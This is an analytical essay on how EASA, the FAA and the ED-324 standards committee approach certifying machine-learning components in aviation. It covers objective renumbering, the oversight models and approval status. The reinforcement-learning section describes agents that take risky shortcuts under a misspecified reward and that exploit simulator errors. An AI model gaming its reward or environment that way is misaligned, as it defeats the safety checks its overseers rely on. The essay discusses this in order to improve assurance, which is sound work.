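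The emphasis of EASA's language has shifted too. Issue 02 defines learning assurance in terms of errors in a learning process. EASA's September paper describes the wider concept of AI assurance as evidence that a system does its job safely and dependably in the conditions declared for it, which sounds closer to what passengers care about. The applicant would still have to document the process, because the description also includes requirements, verification, configuration control, and data collection and labelling.

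EASA has reorganised some of the other objectives to fit the Act. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the agency has matched its ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. EASA has also moved overreliance on the system from ethics to human factors. This seems right, since a pilot who trusts a traffic detector too much is a problem for the safety assessment. CoDANN II, for instance, rated its traffic system on the assumption that pilots would keep looking out of the window as carefully as before.

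### Objections and the missing second half

The consultation was due to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It closed in March 2026, about a month later than that implied. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses to the comments in September.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority. It is therefore objecting to part of what the proposal covers, since Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions under a person's supervision. The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Halldale reports that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand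 or track how they reach their outputs.

Taken literally, that last demand would rule out most of the neural networks for which EASA designed learning assurance. Nobody can follow the landing network's calculation from pixels to runway corners in a way that explains the answer. EASA holds that data, tests, monitoring and partial explanations can together replace some of that understanding. The pilots reasonably argue that the label "AI" should not excuse a lower standard. But "the same standard" can mean the same safety target or the same methods, and a network can meet only the same safety target, because structural coverage provides so little evidence about it.

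The association also wants manufacturers to obtain pilots' collective consent before using data from their flights. This could affect the safety evidence as well as employment relations. If half of a manufacturer's fleet flies mainly in mountains and the pilots there refuse, a model's training and test sets will both contain few mountain takeoffs. The manufacturer would then have to restrict the ODD or collect the missing data another way.

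The proposal is the first of two. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the second would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the individual branches of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan described the second proposal as still to come. EASA's current phase of work runs until 2027, which leaves time for it, but until those rules exist, an applicant's obligations come from the special conditions for its project.

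EASA also has to decide how to treat AI tools that engineers use in development or certification but don't install on the aircraft. One such tool, Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if somebody independently verifies all of its output. For example, a program that suggests labels for runway images could be exempt if people checked every label. If they checked only one in twenty, the developer would be relying on the program for the rest and would have to show that it was dependable enough.

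### How Issue 03 renumbers the objectives

While responses to the first proposal were still pending, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This issue, the last in EASA's current plan, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 ("advanced automation"), in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent.

The paper also renumbers the objectives. Christensen and colleagues traced the ones that matter for their collision-avoidance safety nets.

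| Subject | Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the generalisation gap | LM-04 | S-LM-06 before testing, SU-LM-14 after it |
| Check of that bound on test data | LM-14 | SU-LM-14 |
| Performance of the trained model | LM-09 | SU-LM-10 |
| Tests against each requirement | LM-10 | SU-LM-11, with almost the same wording |
| Stability of the trained model | LM-12 | SU-LM-12 |
| Robustness of the trained model | LM-13 | SU-LM-13 |
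| Stability and robustness on the aircraft computer | IMP-09, IMP-10 | SU-IMP-07 |
| Tests of the installed component against its requirements | IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06, SU-IMP-07 |
| Review of the verification itself | LM-16, IMP-12 | SUR-DA-14, SURK-DA-15 |

The first letters appear to show which techniques an objective covers: supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and knowledge-based systems. If so, the objective requiring a bound before testing applies only to supervised learning, and the one requiring a check of generalisation afterwards does not apply to reinforcement learning. The reviews of the verification apply to more techniques.

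Splitting LM-04 makes the requirement clearer but no easier to meet. The bound set before testing has to come from theory, and Christensen and colleagues expect such bounds to remain too loose for large networks. The later check can use a separate test set. The group's safety net easily satisfies SU-LM-14 because its error at the grid points is zero. A camera system could satisfy it only statistically and would still have no convincing theoretical bound.

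### What counts as an error when an agent learns by trial

In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Unlike in supervised learning, the developer has no labels to compare each action with.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one agent of this kind, which issues instructions to aircraft in a simulated sector of airspace. A neural network takes inputs including the distances, bearings and vertical separations between aircraft, and outputs a probability for each possible action. During training, the agent picks actions according to those probabilities and gets rewards for, among other things, keeping aircraft safely apart and close to their planned routes. The paper also reports a trial in which the finished policy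 runs on live traffic data with no further learning, and the agent does not communicate with pilots.

The definition of learning assurance requires a developer to find and correct errors. For an agent like this, those errors have to be faults in what the developer supplied, such as the reward, the simulator or the choice of practice situations. They can't be the agent's own mistakes in training, because it learns by making thousands of them.

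A small example shows how a reward can be at fault although the training works perfectly. The agent tries to maximise the average of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay and 100 points if two aircraft come too close. A shortcut saves two minutes but carries a 1 per cent risk of a loss of separation. Ignoring γ, the shortcut costs 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average and the longer route costs 2, so a well-trained agent takes the shortcut.

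The fault is the penalty of 100, which implies that a 2 per cent risk is acceptable to save two minutes. No example has a wrong label, and the algorithm has done what the developer asked. Raising the penalty to 100,000 lowers the acceptable risk to 2 in 100,000, but the agent then needs much more practice. If another shortcut carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the agent tries it 1,000 times in training, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never experiences a loss of separation there. In that case, it would learn to treat the shortcut as safe. Correcting the reward does not help unless the developer also makes the rare events common enough in the simulator.

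*RL-STPA* (2026) is a more systematic way of looking for such faults. It adapts an established form of hazard analysis to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a drone that navigates and lands by itself. Analysts divide the task into smaller ones, identify unsafe actions and work out how they could lead to a loss. They then change the training, evaluate the new agent and repeat the whole process until the agent meets all the safety criteria.

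This fits the words "identified and corrected" quite well, because each pass leaves a record of a hazard, its cause in the training and the change that dealt with it. But as with a reused test set, the agent may have improved only on the scenarios the analysts found. The developer would need to test the agent on new scenarios, ideally from people who did not take part in the analysis.

New scenarios are easier to generate in a simulator than to collect in flight. By the 3/p rule, 300,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but only in the simulator. Agents are good at exploiting whatever their training environment rewards, including its errors. If simulated aircraft turn slightly too quickly, an agent can learn a policy that relies on turns no real aircraft can make. The applicant would have to show that the simulator is accurate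 in the situations the agent's policy leads to, which may differ from the ones the simulator's designers checked.

The agent also influences its own inputs, because each instruction changes where the aircraft will be a minute later. An ODD that only lists ranges for separate moments would miss sequences of ordinary states that lead to a dangerous one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* addresses this by building its assurance argument iteratively, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. On balance, "errors identified and corrected" can keep its meaning for reinforcement learning, but the evidence has to be about the reward and the simulator instead of the labels, and there is much less experience with either.

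### Symbolic AI and systems without a supervisor

Symbolic AI, which EASA calls logic- and knowledge-based AI, reaches conclusions by reasoning over stored facts and rules. Waller includes expert systems, reasoning engines, and search and optimisation methods in this category. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from conventional programs with hand-written rules because the reasoning engine draws inferences that nobody wrote down.

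Errors are easier to recognise in a system like this than in a network because an engineer can read each rule and the system can usually list the ones it used. The difficulty comes from combinations of rules. "Shut down an engine that is on fire" and "never shut down the only working engine" are both sensible, but they conflict if the only working engine catches fire. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, which a team could review in a few weeks, but there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, too many to review. Formal verification suits this problem well because the rules already have a precise meaning, although it would not reveal a rule that was precise but wrong.

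Level 3 raises the separate question of who corrects the system when it fails. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 describes two arrangements. Under remote oversight, a person steps in after an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human overseer. EASA means both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Remote oversight can plausibly do that if the alert comes early enough. It is harder to see how delegated oversight can, since the overseer is a machine, and EASA would be relying heavily on Article 108, which requires it only to take Article 14 into account.

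The oversight system would also need assurance. If it is a conventional program that checks simple limits, existing methods are enough. If it has to assess a traffic situation as a person would, it may need a learned component too, and it could then fail in the same situations as the system it oversees.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B systems, which no human can override, in 2050. Such long-range forecasts are unreliable in a fast-changing field, but they suggest that the Level 3 guidance is meant to prepare for future systems.

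A more immediate change is what EASA calls "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, as mefby summarises it, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a minimum level, and an EASA board would judge each case.

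The case for this is strong in principle. If a traffic detector prevents ten collisions for each one it causes, more people will die if it is kept out of cockpits. But the applicant needs reliable figures for both the collisions prevented and those caused, and a lower assurance level means less evidence about how the system fails. EASA would let applicants collect data in "shadow operations", in which the system runs without controlling anything. Applicants could use this data to measure how often the detector misses an aircraft, but not to find out whether pilots will look out of the window less once they have it. Whether the detector improves safety may depend on that.

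### ED-324: what the draft standard covers

Specifications set out what an applicant has to show, and aviation usually relies on industry standards for how to show it. DO-178C is the standard for software in both the United States and Europe. In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE created a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Companies, universities and the aviation authorities take part in the committee.

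SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The draft covers airborne and air traffic systems, and both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The first issue deals only with supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, up to level C or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. If the ordinary safety assessment assigns a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. The committee left information security and human factors to separate reports.

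The life cycle resembles EASA's W-shaped process. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the applicant first defines the requirements and architecture of the machine-learning constituent, then manages the data and designs the model, validating the requirements and verifying the results. The existing standards for software and electronic hardware then apply to the constituent unchanged.

A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, such as a landing system in which one processor prepares the images and another runs the network. It may also be part of a single piece of software, such as a small network inside a flight management program. The distinction affects where engineers compare the trained and installed models. When a constituent spans several processors, each can pass its own tests even though together they change the result, for example if one rounds a value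 that another needs at full precision. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore stress that engineers can judge the match only after integration.

In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Once a model is on the aircraft, they treat it as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Together, these positions imply that a model is incorrect only if its error rate exceeds the threshold, so a single wrong answer is not a defect.

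This is consistent, and it spares engineers from investigating every miss as a programming mistake. But it depends heavily on the threshold. SMIRK's developers took theirs from an example, and the sign classifier's developers chose theirs arbitrarily.

### Delays and disputes over the standard

An SAE ballot on the draft in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation that August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but it missed the June date. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a committee meeting on 7 December and a target date of 31 December. Given the earlier delay, publication could well slip into 2027.

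ED-324's title has become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) described the document as a "process standard" for development and certification approval. By December 2026, the title referred to "development and assurance considerations".

The supporting documents will take longer. EUROCAE now expects the worked use cases, originally due in the second quarter of 2026, by the end of June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. Applicants may therefore have the standard for several months before they have its examples. This gap is serious because a phrase such as "sufficient data" means little until an applicant can see what the committee accepted as sufficient in a particular case.

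EASA worries that ED-324 will come too late to support its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has also set conditions for recognising the standard. It must serve air traffic systems as well as aircraft, cover the whole path from requirements to the installed constituent, and reflect experience from several use cases and current certification projects.

The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The standard therefore stops at level C, as EASA's text does, so the two are at least compatible. This leaves the collision-avoidance networks without guidance, although the evidence for them can be stronger than for most level C systems.

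The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how the developer worked and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has proposed six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements and then demonstrate. EASA's Issue 02 has something close to each of them.

| FAA characteristic | What it measures | Closest EASA objectives |
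|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Performance (LM-09) |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Requirements and robustness (LM-10, LM-13) |
| Expected error | The statistical error on new predictions | Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) |
| Level of confidence | How good an output is, in statistical terms | Checks on outputs in service (EXP-05 to EXP-07) |
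| Sensitivity | How much a disturbed input changes the output | Stability (LM-12) |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid inputs | Data verification (DM-07) |

So the authorities mostly want the same measurements but disagree about how much the rest of the process adds. The FAA has a good argument, since a tidy process can produce a bad model and passengers' safety depends on the model. But several of the FAA's characteristics mean little without a record of the process. If a team tests twenty models on the same images and submits the one that scored best by luck, an assessor could learn this only from a log of how the team used its test set.

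The two sides also define unintended behaviour differently. The FAA uses the term for what a model does with inputs outside its ODD. Aviation engineers normally use it for any behaviour that no requirement specifies, inside or outside the ODD. A network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them fits the engineers' definition. Under the FAA's, it would only have some error in its intended behaviour, as long as the pictures were inside the ODD. Unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense is much easier to deal with, because a check on the inputs can block most of it, but this definition leaves out the failures that made learning assurance necessary.

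### The FAA's route through individual projects

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA prefers to work within existing certification processes and to add new methods only where those are clearly insufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a bottom-up strategy, in contrast to EASA's top-down one. The FAA settles new questions for each project in an issue paper, which records what the applicant and the agency have agreed. It expects general standards to follow from experience.

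The contrast between EASA and the FAA is smaller in practice. EASA also settles questions project by project, through special conditions and review items, and will continue to do so until its rules are complete. Both authorities want models that stop learning before they enter service, and both prefer to start with less critical functions. The FAA's roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, so that designers and developers remain accountable for what their systems do.

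| | EASA | ED-324 draft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Up to C at first | Up to C | Starting low, for example at D |
| Learning in service | Not allowed | Not covered | Not in early approvals |
| Main evidence | Process, data and test results | Process and performance thresholds | Measured characteristics of the finished model |
| Present route to approval | Special conditions | None until publication | Issue papers |

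The FAA and EASA differ on where experience should come from. The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as test beds, while EASA's limit depends on the assurance level. Cargo flights put fewer people at risk and can produce a lot of data quickly. But a detector's success over a million drone flights at 100 metres is weak evidence that it will work on an airliner's approach, where the scenes and speeds are different. Such experience would be better evidence for the process than for a particular failure rate.

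NASA's 2024 recommendations, by Agogino and colleagues, cover both evidence and process and so fall between the two positions, but they do not settle how much evidence is enough. EASA and the standards committee avoid the hardest part of that question by stopping at level C, whereas the FAA can answer it for one applicant at a time, so neither approach gives a general answer. US research on the problem continues, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

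Manufacturers have a strong interest in agreement between regulators because they sell the same equipment on both sides of the Atlantic. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three of these manufacturers, warn that duplicate certification could make machine learning too expensive to use. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects, recognise each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and endorse ED-324 once it exists. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said that regular leadership reviews would track certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). This commits the agencies to regular meetings, but not to accepting the same evidence.

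### Has anyone approved a learned component?

The best-documented success is the small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The FAA made no concession for the network being only one part of a larger program.

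This settles how Collins can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report the last step, which is approval of equipment that contains the network. The function is also about as easy as a learned component gets, since it imitates a known algorithm and only advises the pilot.

In Europe, several manufacturers have applied under special conditions based on the concept papers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. PilotEye, one of the candidates, was still undergoing certification that October. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work listed a roadmap, concept papers, the proposed specifications and research, but no approved product. EASA said people were already "exploring" AI for cockpit assistance and air traffic control.

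An approval may have gone unnoticed, since authorities do not always announce how equipment works inside. But an applicant would benefit from publicizing the first approval under learning assurance, so the long absence of news makes it more likely that there has been none. If so, EASA is writing general rules before any applicant has taken a component through the whole process. Even one completed case would help the second proposal, because only a completed case can show which objectives an authority accepted as met, and on how much evidence.
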